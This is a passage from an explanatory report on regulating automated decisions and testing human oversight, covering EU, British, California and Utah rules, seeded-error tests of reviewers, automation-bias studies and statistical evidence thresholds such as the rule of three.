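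The older restriction still largely applies to health data and other sensitive data. An organisation may use such data in a solely automated significant decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law calls for the decision and a substantial public interest condition is also met.

The British statute defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The statute sets no number of minutes or cases that would make involvement "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation that certain arrangements do or do not count, without a new Act of Parliament.

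The reform is attractive for decisions that are numerous, minor and easy to correct, because requiring a person to approve each one would leave her less time for contested cases. Its weakness is that the right to human review usually applies only after the decision, and helps only people who use it. A regulator can check whether this matters in practice by asking a company how many people request review and how many decisions change as a result. Few requests might mean that the decisions are good, or that customers do not understand the notice.

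### California reserves some decisions for people

California has gone further for decisions about health coverage. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and disability insurers that use software to review whether care is justified. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the tools must use specified information and apply it fairly. The statute also forbids the software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

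This rule does not ban all automated claims decisions. Software can still approve care, and a refusal because a policy excludes cosmetic surgery or the patient's coverage has lapsed may involve no judgment of medical necessity. State insurance law also generally does not apply to employers that pay for workers' health care directly, since federal law governs those plans.

A 2026 statute, Assembly Bill 1979, extends the principle from insurance to clinical care. According to Holland & Knight, it requires clinicians to exercise independent professional judgment when AI informs their decisions and bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions. The firm warns more generally that human review may offer little protection if it is nominal, delayed or cannot change the recommendation.

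Dismissal has been more contentious. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, though lawmakers can revive such a proposal in any session. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions are less strict. From January 1, 2027, covered businesses that dismiss workers without human involvement must let them either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

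The regulations do not treat a decision as automated if there is human involvement, which means that a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is closer to the GDPR's approach than to that of Senate Bill 1120, which bars software from refusing care as medically unnecessary even if there is an appeal process.

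### Utah's definition of meaningful review

On November 24, 2026, Utah's AI policy office, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, posted draft legislation on clinical AI for the 2027 session. It has no bill number, and the office describes it as "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a commentary on the draft, explains that it sorts systems into three classes:

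- **Assistive.** The system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an affirmative decision.
- **Directive.** The system carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol.
- **Integrated autonomous.** The system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

Prescription renewal software that waits for a doctor's signature would be assistive. If it sent renewals by itself under a protocol listing the permitted drugs and conditions, it would probably be directive. Directive and integrated autonomous software could both operate in Utah only under a sandbox agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability, so the boundary between the two categories matters less than it might seem.

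Under the draft, meaningful review means that a provider evaluates the specific output for the individual patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five arrangements from this definition, and the renewal service has an equivalent of each.

| What does not count | What it would look like in prescription renewal |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of outputs | A doctor reads one renewal in ten |
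| Checking after the output has reached the patient | A doctor reads Monday's renewals on Friday |
| Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete | A clerk checks that every box contains an answer |
| Letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it | The software sends each renewal after ten minutes if the doctor does not object |
| Review with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | A doctor signs 400 renewals an hour without opening the records |

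In Utah, the fourth exclusion settles the question Baum and Laux raised about approval buttons and countdowns. A countdown would not count as meaningful review, even if the doctor watched every case closely. The rule is sensible for classifying systems because a regulator can check it by looking at the software, but it gives little indication of which arrangement catches more errors.

The fifth exclusion is more ambitious and much harder to apply. A clinic might introduce renewal software with a doctor who reads 20 cases an hour, then cut staff until she has to read 400. The software may then no longer be assistive, even though nobody has changed it, and the clinic may need a sandbox agreement that it doesn't have. That would be the right result, because the doctor would have stopped deciding. But how many cases are "too many" depends on the task, so an inspector would need the clinic's caseloads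 and review times, and some evidence of how quickly a competent doctor can do the work.

Utah already permits sampling or later review in the later phases of some sandbox pilots, including August AI's refill service, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The draft's definition would prevent a company from presenting those phases as ordinary human review and leaving the sandbox. Utah would thus allow, under supervision, some arrangements that California's Assembly Bill 1979 appears to prohibit.

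### One refused claim in three places

A patient asks her private health insurer to pay for an MRI scan of her knee, and software refuses the request because it classifies the scan as not medically necessary. At the same company, software also refuses another customer's claim for a stolen bicycle, without using health data. The insurer's duties depend on where it operates.

| What happens | EU, under the GDPR | Britain, under the 2025 reform | California |
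|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses the scan alone | Prohibited without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Prohibited unless the patient explicitly consents, or a contract or law calls for it and a public interest condition applies | Prohibited, because the refusal rests on medical necessity |
| A doctor signs the refusal without reading the file | Probably the same, since she has no real influence | Probably the same, since her involvement is not meaningful | Prohibited, because she has not considered the patient's history |
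| A competent doctor reads the file and decides to refuse | Outside Article 22 | Outside the rules on automated decisions | Permitted |
| Software refuses the bicycle claim alone | Needs a contractual necessity, a law or explicit consent | Permitted with safeguards, including human intervention on request | Outside Senate Bill 1120; ordinary insurance law applies |

European and British law treat the scan similarly but differ on the bicycle claim. Under the GDPR, the insurer must first find an exception that allows it to automate the decision. It might argue that automation is necessary to perform the contract, but a customer could reply that insurers handled bicycle claims for decades without it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that the insurer's argument would not fail merely because a human could make the decision. In Britain, the insurer doesn't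 need an exception, but it must tell the customer about the automated decision and involve a person if he asks.

The insurer's options for lawfully automating the scan decision differ by jurisdiction. In the EU it might seek the patient's explicit consent, although it is doubtful that her consent would be valid if she can't get her claim processed without it. British law recognises insurance as a purpose that can satisfy the public interest condition, so the insurer may be able to rely on that instead. In California, neither consent nor a right of appeal would make automation lawful, because the statute requires a qualified person to make the medical judgment.

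A law may also treat approvals and refusals differently. If the software had approved the scan, Senate Bill 1120 would not have required a physician. Similarly, an exception in German data protection law lets insurers automate a decision that grants the customer's request. An insurer in either place could automate most of its approvals and have its doctors concentrate on possible refusals.

The AI Act might not apply to either claim. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines will determine which pricing models are included. On an ordinary reading, refusing a claim is neither pricing nor risk assessment. But Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to grant or deny essential benefits, including health care. If a public health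 fund used the same software to refuse the scan, the system would probably be high-risk. From December 2027, the fund would then need trained people able to override the system, but Article 14 would not require any of them to approve the refusal first.

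## How to test whether a human reviewer catches errors

Under many of the laws described above, it matters whether a reviewer can change a decision, but the usual compliance checks don't show whether she does so when the system is wrong. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turned the Act's duties into activities that an assessor could carry out. Five of the seven activities they list for technical robustness test the system's behaviour. All seven for human oversight check arrangements, such as whether an operator can take control and whether logs record what the system did, so an assessor could complete them without learning whether the operator has ever noticed a mistake.

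A seeded-error test directly measures whether a reviewer catches errors. The tester places known mistakes among the reviewer's ordinary cases and counts how many she corrects. Airports run a similar test on security screeners, in which software adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it.

### Choosing and placing the errors

The test begins with a written list of the errors that matter. For prescription renewals, the list might include renewing a tablet for a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated, overlooking a dangerous second medicine, and renewing a drug that a specialist has stopped. As far as possible, the errors should be ones the system has made. A doctor may catch every tenfold overdose but miss every subtle drug interaction, so a test made up of overdoses would overstate her ability to catch errors. It helps to report a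 catch rate for each kind of error, and to have two clinicians outside the test agree beforehand on the right answer to every case with a planted error.

Seeding errors among live cases is risky because one that the reviewer misses could reach a real patient. For this reason, the human oversight guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, recommends a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, but only in test environments. However, reviewers may work more carefully when they know they are in a test.

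The airport method avoids much of this problem because nobody is carrying the fictional weapon. A clinic could invent a patient, or reuse an old case with an altered output, and block the result before it reaches the pharmacy. It would have to test the block first. If the clinic can't reliably block the result, or if a fictional case would delay a real patient's urgent scan, it is better to run the test on a replica of the working system. AESIA allows its forced-error mode to be used at any time in a replica with data and cases like the real ones.

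Reviewers may know that the clinic seeds errors, but they must not know which cases it has altered. Small clues can reveal a seeded case, such as an invented patient with no earlier appointments. Reviewers also talk to one another, so each seeded case is usable only for a short time. They may be unusually careful if the clinic seeds errors only during one test month. If it seeds a few all year instead, any extra care becomes part of the normal service, and the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors reflects the service patients get.

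### Matching the real workload

Errors are harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Laboratory studies of AI often include far more AI errors than a clinic would see. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, and half the scans included at least one false alarm from the software. This is a reasonable way to study how false alarms influence radiologists, since a realistic mix would have required many more scans. But a hospital could not use such a sample to estimate how often its own reviewers catch errors.

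Keeping seeded errors rare makes the test longer. If the renewal software is wrong in 2% of cases, adding 50 seeded errors to 10,000 renewals raises the error rate that reviewers face to only about 2.5%. Doctors who read 20 cases an hour need 500 hours to review all 10,000, which is most of a month's work for four people. A doctor who signs 400 an hour needs 25 hours, and the clinic must test her at that speed if that is how she normally works.

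Time pressure also changes how people review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Some concentrated on borderline cases or chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A seeded-error test should therefore record which cases the reviewer never opened, because an error she didn't look at calls for a different remedy from one she looked at and accepted.

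### Counting catches and wrongful overrides

An error counts as caught only if the reviewer prevents a wrong decision from taking effect. If she notices a wrong dose but replaces it with another wrong dose, she hasn't caught the error.

The test must also count wrongful overrides, where the reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one. For renewals, this usually means sending a patient to an unnecessary appointment. Independent clinicians should judge the overridden cases without knowing which answer came from the software, or they may favour their colleague.

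Small tests give imprecise results. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 seeded errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If the reviewer catches 120 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. These intervals are calculated as if each case were an independent trial, so they are too narrow when a test pools several reviewers who differ widely in skill.

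The clinic should repeat the test after a major software update, after a change in caseload, and at regular intervals in between. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, because people practise less and get less feedback. But one bad round is weak evidence that reviewing has got worse, since a fall from 30 errors caught out of 50 to 25 could easily be chance.

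### When review adds errors

A reviewer who catches most errors can still make the service worse. The table shows one reviewer's results across 10,000 cases. She catches 60% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs.

| | System wrong in 2% of cases | System wrong in 0.2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 20 |
| Errors she catches | 120 | 12 |
| Errors she misses | 80 | 8 |
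| Correct outputs she wrongly overrides | 98 | about 100 |
| Errors after review | 178 | about 108 |

With the less accurate system, her review reduces the number of errors by only 22. With the more accurate one, her review increases errors more than fivefold, because she has few errors to catch and many correct outputs that she can turn into errors.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer catches more errors than she introduces by overriding correct outputs. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *w* the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, this means *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*, or equivalently *e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*). For this reviewer, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, the threshold is 1% divided by 61%, or about 1.6%. If the system's error rate is lower than that, her review adds more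 errors than it removes.

If the 60% comes from a test with only 50 seeded errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The total would be about 206 errors at the low rate and 153 at the high rate, compared with 200 for the system alone, so the test can't show that she helps. Sampling error in the wrongful override rate matters just as much. Five wrongful overrides among 500 correct outputs is 1%, but the interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, and at 2.3% she would raise the total from 200 to about 305.

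The rule counts all errors equally, but they are rarely equally serious. An unnecessary appointment is a nuisance, while a harmful renewal can put someone in hospital. With the more accurate system, the reviewer prevents 12 harmful renewals and causes about 100 unnecessary appointments. That is worthwhile if a harmful renewal is more than about eight times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, and many clinicians would surely say it is. A regulator can account for this by multiplying the number of each kind of error by an agreed weight for its severity. It should agree on the weights before the test, as it does with the acceptance criterion.

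The table also uses the same catch and override rates for the reviewer with both systems. A reviewer who sees one error in 500 cases probably catches fewer than 60% of the errors, and may override the system less often too. The clinic therefore can't reuse her old rates when the software improves.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Recent trials have applied the seeded-error method to doctors who use chatbots. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT. The trial involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The trial randomly assigned some to receive error-free suggestions and others to receive suggestions containing deliberate,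 clinically significant errors. The physicians exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians against bad advice. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how they would have done with no advice.

An older experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the readers believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often the readers gave the correct rating:

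| Readers | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, a very high error rate for a commercial product. These conditions could bias the result in either direction. Readers who noticed so many errors might become more suspicious than usual, but volunteers in a laboratory have less to lose by accepting a bad suggestion.

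A randomised crossover study of knee MRI allows a better estimate, because it recorded what each clinician decided both with and without AI. In a real clinic, nobody usually knows what the doctor would have decided alone. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 scans for a torn ligament twice, two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but in 132 of the 8,000 readings with AI, it misled a clinician who had been right without it.

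Bauer quotes the study's finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance. The figure is accurate, but it makes the clinicians sound like worse reviewers than they were. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about 67% of those. They changed a correct AI diagnosis to a wrong one less than 1% of the time. Their involvement cut the error rate from about 9% with the AI alone to 3.6%.

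Automation bias still lowered the catch rate by about ten percentage points. Without seeing the AI's answer, the same clinicians were right in about 77% of the readings that the AI got wrong. They seem not to have noticed the effect, since all 20 of those interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. A regulator therefore can't learn much about automation bias by asking reviewers whether they have it.

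These reviewers helped partly because the AI was wrong so often. If their catch and override rates stayed the same, they would add more errors than they removed once the AI was wrong in fewer than about 1% of cases.

### Drivers taking back control

A driver who supervises an automated car is also a reviewer, but she may have only a few seconds to act before a crash. Researchers therefore measure whether drivers resume control and how long they take to do it.

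In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take control of the car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those who were doing something else, such as reading, tended to respond more slowly. A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds. A company that designs its warning around the average driver would leave the slowest without enough time, so a regulator should ask for the whole range of takeover times.

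A driver who is watching the road may still fail to step in. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people drove on a test track for about 30 minutes in a car that they had to supervise, although its automation worked almost perfectly. The car then approached an obstacle that it would not avoid, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers had reminded drivers to pay attention and had told some of them explicitly about the system's limits. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but did not prevent the crashes.

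This was in effect a seeded-error test with one error per driver, and 72% of the drivers caught it. The cars are now old, and the figure would differ with another car or a clearer warning. But the problem is likely to last, because the drivers had learned from half an hour of good performance to expect the car to cope. A camera that checks where a driver is looking can't detect that expectation.

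### What override rates and review times reveal

Companies often have data on how frequently reviewers override a system and how long they spend on each case. Checking these figures costs much less than running a seeded-error test and can reveal plainly inadequate review, but it can't show that review is good.

The reviewer in the earlier table overrides 218 of 10,000 outputs when the system is wrong in 2% of cases, and leaves 178 errors. A reviewer who overrode 218 outputs at random would catch about four errors and replace about 214 correct outputs with wrong ones, leaving roughly 410 errors. Both have an override rate of 2.2%, so that rate can't be used to tell them apart. The agreement rate, which matters in Utah's prescribing pilot, has the same weakness because it only counts the cases that nobody overrode.

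An override rate is more informative when the regulator knows how often the system is wrong. If independent checks find errors in 2% of cases and reviewers override only 0.1%, the reviewers can't be catching more than one error in 20, even if every override is right. A very low override rate is therefore a warning sign unless the system is very accurate.

Time per case can also rule out careful review if it was too short to read the file. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches.

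Nobody can read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the doctors were not reviewing individual cases. The figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Simply matching treatments to diagnoses might usually give the right answer, and only an independent review of a sample of the claims could establish whether it does.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures, used simple sorting technology rather than AI, and did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is refused may still have to pay the bill or appeal. Members of Congress asked the company for documents, and customers sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of that case to continue.

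Longer reviews are not necessarily more accurate. In the knee study, specialists working without AI averaged 8.8 seconds per scan and were right 96.5% of the time, while clinicians from outside the specialty averaged 16.1 seconds and were right 79.0% of the time. A rule requiring every reviewer to spend at least 15 seconds would have slowed the specialists without helping the other clinicians. Minimum times are useful mainly for detecting cases like Cigna's.

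### What official guidance leaves out

Under AESIA's guide on human oversight, the provider builds a forced-error mode, in which the system deliberately makes mistakes, and the deployer uses it before launch and to train staff. In one example, software that proposes insulin doses suggests a dose that is wrong given a patient's abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the error, mark it and enter the correct dose.

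The guide is not binding, and it doesn't specify how many errors to use, how rare they should be, or what catch rate is good enough. It also doesn't recommend counting wrongful overrides. A hospital could show its doctors five obviously wrong doses in a training session, record five catches, and reasonably claim to have followed the guide.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, starts from what the human is supposed to achieve. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three aims of increasing difficulty:

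- **Handover.** The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, as a driver does.
- **Error detection.** The person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy.** The person and the system together do better than either would alone.

What to measure depends on the aim of the review. A test of handover should measure how quickly the reviewer takes over, and a test of error detection should measure the share of errors the reviewer catches. Synergy means that the person and the system do better together than either does alone. The break-even rule tests only part of this, because it compares reviewed decisions with those of the system alone, but not with those of the person alone. The clinicians in the knee study achieved synergy on average. They were right 87.2% of the time alone, the AI was right about 91% of the time, and together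 they were right 96.4% of the time.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who oversees a system, what information they receive, and what they can do about a problem. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people formally shared the oversight and each might leave it to the other. An organisation can find such a weakness by filling in the template, before it spends a month seeding errors to test its reviewers.

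But completing a template doesn't produce a catch rate, and Gaube and colleagues concede that compliance with oversight rules is difficult to test because the criteria are hard to turn into measurements. The framework is more useful for explaining a bad result. Suppose doctors miss most of the patients whose kidneys have deteriorated. The latest kidney result may not appear on their screen, or it may appear where nobody looks. Doctors may see it and misjudge its importance, or recognise the danger but lack permission to stop the renewal. Each cause needs a different repair, and the catch rate alone would not show which cause is responsible.

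### Ben Green's objection and the case for better review

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that fixing human review is the right response. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of defending its decision to use the algorithm. If so, a reviewer who does not catch errors is worse than no reviewer, because her presence helped to get the system approved.

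Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, and then to produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public could examine both before the agency went ahead. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, since policies usually assume without evidence that the reviewer protects people.

Some evidence suggests that his view of reviewers is too pessimistic. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average of three other language models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6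 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The improvement is encouraging, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so warnings were useful far more often than they would be in a clinic. The method also depends on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors. If all four miss the same error, a green light would make the physician more confident in a wrong answer.

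Another approach is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers identified a range of uncertain outputs in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. By combining results from the two rounds they had already run, they estimated that withholding the AI's answer in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not test the method on clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores a related method that withholds certain predictions, with particular concern for patient groups for whom a system is less accurate.

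A clinic can also send the reviewer fewer cases. With the system that makes 20 errors in 10,000 cases, reviewing every case raised the total to about 108. If the clinic could identify 500 riskier cases containing 15 of those errors, the same reviewer would catch nine of them and spoil about five correct outputs. The total would fall from 20 to about 16, and she would have 20 times as long for each case. This works only if the clinic can tell which cases are risky, for example because they involve a particular drug or an elderly patient. The system's own reports of uncertainty are a less reliable guide.

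Better design therefore answers part of Green's first criticism but not his second, because it can't justify an algorithm that an agency should not be using. His demand for evidence also still stands, because a clinic can't know that a new screen layout has improved review until it measures again how many errors reviewers catch and how often they wrongly override the system. A regulator can demand the same evidence from any company that names a human reviewer as a safeguard. If the company can't show what she catches, the regulator should not count her as a safeguard and should ask whether the system would be acceptable without her.

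## How much evidence a system needs before it acts alone

When no reviewer reliably catches a system's errors, a regulator has to judge the system by its own results. Five choices determine what those results can show: what the system is compared with, which outcome is measured, what result counts as passing, how many cases are tested, and how closely those cases match real use. A poor choice on any of them can make a weak system look strong, so the regulator should settle all five before testing starts.

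### Choosing the comparator

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and treatment works best if a doctor finds the damage early. A regulator could compare software that detects the condition with a leading expert or with the care patients now get. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that a rigorous reading of retinal photographs would identify. It also reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have the recommended eye exams.

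At the highest of those rates, current care would find about 365 of every 1,000 patients with the disease. Software that detects 87% of cases would find about 870 if every patient had a photograph taken at an ordinary doctor's visit, and about 435 if only half did. The software could do worse than the best experts and still find more disease than current care does. This calculation slightly overstates the software's advantage, because a patient it flags must still see a specialist.

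A driverless car can be compared with the average human driver or with an attentive one. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger point out in *Rise of the machines* (2026), so comparing a car with it shows whether the car crashes less than people do now. Testing whether the car drives as well as a person can requires comparing it with an attentive driver. Waymo does this in some of its collision-avoidance tests, using a driver who is attentive and unimpaired, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively.

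The existing average is the better starting point for a regulator who wants fewer people hurt. But a system with a good average can still do things no careful driver would do, such as passing a stopped school bus, so the regulator may need separate requirements for that behaviour.

### Choosing what to measure

The standard measures for a diagnostic system are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A system with poor sensitivity misses people who then go untreated, and one with poor specificity sends healthy people to specialists.

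Neither measure shows whether patients keep their sight. Blindness may take years to develop, and road deaths are rare, so testers usually measure something earlier or more common, such as retinal damage or minor injuries. This works only if the link between the measured outcome and the serious harm stays the same when software replaces a person.

Testers also need to know the right answer in each case. The easiest answer to get is the decision a clinician has already made, but comparing the software's decisions with clinicians' decisions measures only agreement. Suppose clinicians are wrong in 5 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the software agrees with them in 95. If the five disagreements are the five cases the clinicians got wrong, the software has made no errors. If the clinicians were right in all five disagreements, the software has made ten errors, because it was wrong in those five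 cases and also repeated the clinicians' five errors. An agreement rate of 95% could therefore mean an error rate anywhere from 0% to 10%. Even software that agreed with the clinicians in every case would have a 5% error rate, because it would repeat all their errors.

*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* compared software with radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. The software flagged 62 of the 64 X-rays that radiologists had called abnormal, but also 112 of the 458 that they had called normal. The agreement rate counts all 112 as software errors. Some were plain mistakes, such as taking a nipple shadow for a lung abnormality, but others may have shown old rib fractures or small, long-standing nodules that radiologists had seen no reason to mention.

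Better evidence comes from a source that neither the software nor the ordinary clinician controls, such as a biopsy, a more accurate scan, or several experts who don't know the software's answer. Even experts can be a weak reference if they have too little information. In the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, a more detailed scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but specialists reading photographs had identified it in only six of them.

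### Setting the acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion needs a floor, which is the level of performance that a trial must show the system exceeds. People often confuse this floor with the result the developer hopes to get. In the diabetic-eye trial, the floor for sensitivity was 75% and the target was 85%. The system achieved 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Abràmoff and colleagues describe this as exceeding the 85% endpoint, which is true of the estimate. But the interval includes values below 85%, so the trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75% or less without ruling out one slightly below 85%. To be confident that sensitivity was at least 85%, a regulator would have needed a larger trial or a better result.

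When a system is compared with a person, the regulator can ask the company to show either that the system is better or that it is not worse by more than an agreed margin. Statisticians call the second a non-inferiority test. The margin largely determines how many cases the test needs. Suppose doctors make harmful renewals in 1% of cases and the software is equally good. If the regulator will accept a rate of up to 1.5%, a test of about 2,400 cases has an 80% chance of showing that the software qualifies. A limit of 1.1% would require about 60,000 cases for the same chance.

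The regulator must also set how many attempts a company gets. Suppose software passes if it handles 300 renewals without a harmful error. Software that makes harmful errors in 1% of renewals has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company can test ten batches of 300 and submit the best, the chance rises to about 40%.

### The rule of three

A company may report that its system made no serious errors in testing. A short calculation based on the number of cases tested shows how reassuring this is.

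Suppose the system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it handles one case correctly is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it handles *n* cases in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore *np* ≈ 3, and

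*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three: after *n* independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this would allow in 100,000 decisions | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 cases gets this clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | Practically zero |

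The upper bound is the highest failure rate the test hasn't ruled out, not an estimate of how often the system fails. A system with 250 clean cases might be almost perfect, but the test hasn't shown it. One stage of Utah's prescribing pilot has 250 cases. Even if all of them were clean, they wouldn't show that the software matches doctors who make harmful renewals 1% of the time, because that takes 300 clean cases.

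A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/*n*. With one failure in 1,000 cases, the system might fail in as many as 0.47% of cases. A regulator can allow for this by deciding in advance on a larger sample and the number of failures it will permit.

### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes independent cases. If 50 patients each renew 20 prescriptions, the company has 1,000 renewals but perhaps little more than 50 independent tests, because an error in processing one patient's record may recur in all 20 renewals. With 50 cases, the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. The same problem arises when all the images come from one camera or all the miles are driven in one neighbourhood. A regulator should therefore ask how many patients, clinics and cameras the test included, as well as how many decisions.

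The sample must also resemble the people the system will serve. In the earlier example, the software failed the 1% of patients who took a particular second medicine. A representative test of 1,000 cases would include about ten of them, and software that handled all ten correctly could still fail about a quarter of such patients. A regulator who worries about a particular group therefore needs enough cases from that group.

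The rule also fails when the software changes, because a clean record applies only to the version tested. One inexpensive remedy is to run the new version on the old test cases. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of an FDA record, describes such a test for an update to the diabetic eye disease system. On the original trial's data, sensitivity rose from 87.37% to 87.69% and specificity from 89.53% to 90.07%, but the share of patients for whom the system could give a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%.

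This method works well for checking whether an update has damaged something that used to work. It becomes less reliable each time the developer reuses the cases, because the developer may gradually tune the software to them. An independent body can reduce that risk by keeping the cases secret. Old images also can't test new equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the system's maker ran at eight primary care sites when it adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina.

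### The diabetic-eye trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that didn't need a clinician to interpret the image or the result. The trial behind that decision is an example of good evidence for a narrow task. Its safeguards against bias mattered because IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, and several of the researchers had ties to the company.

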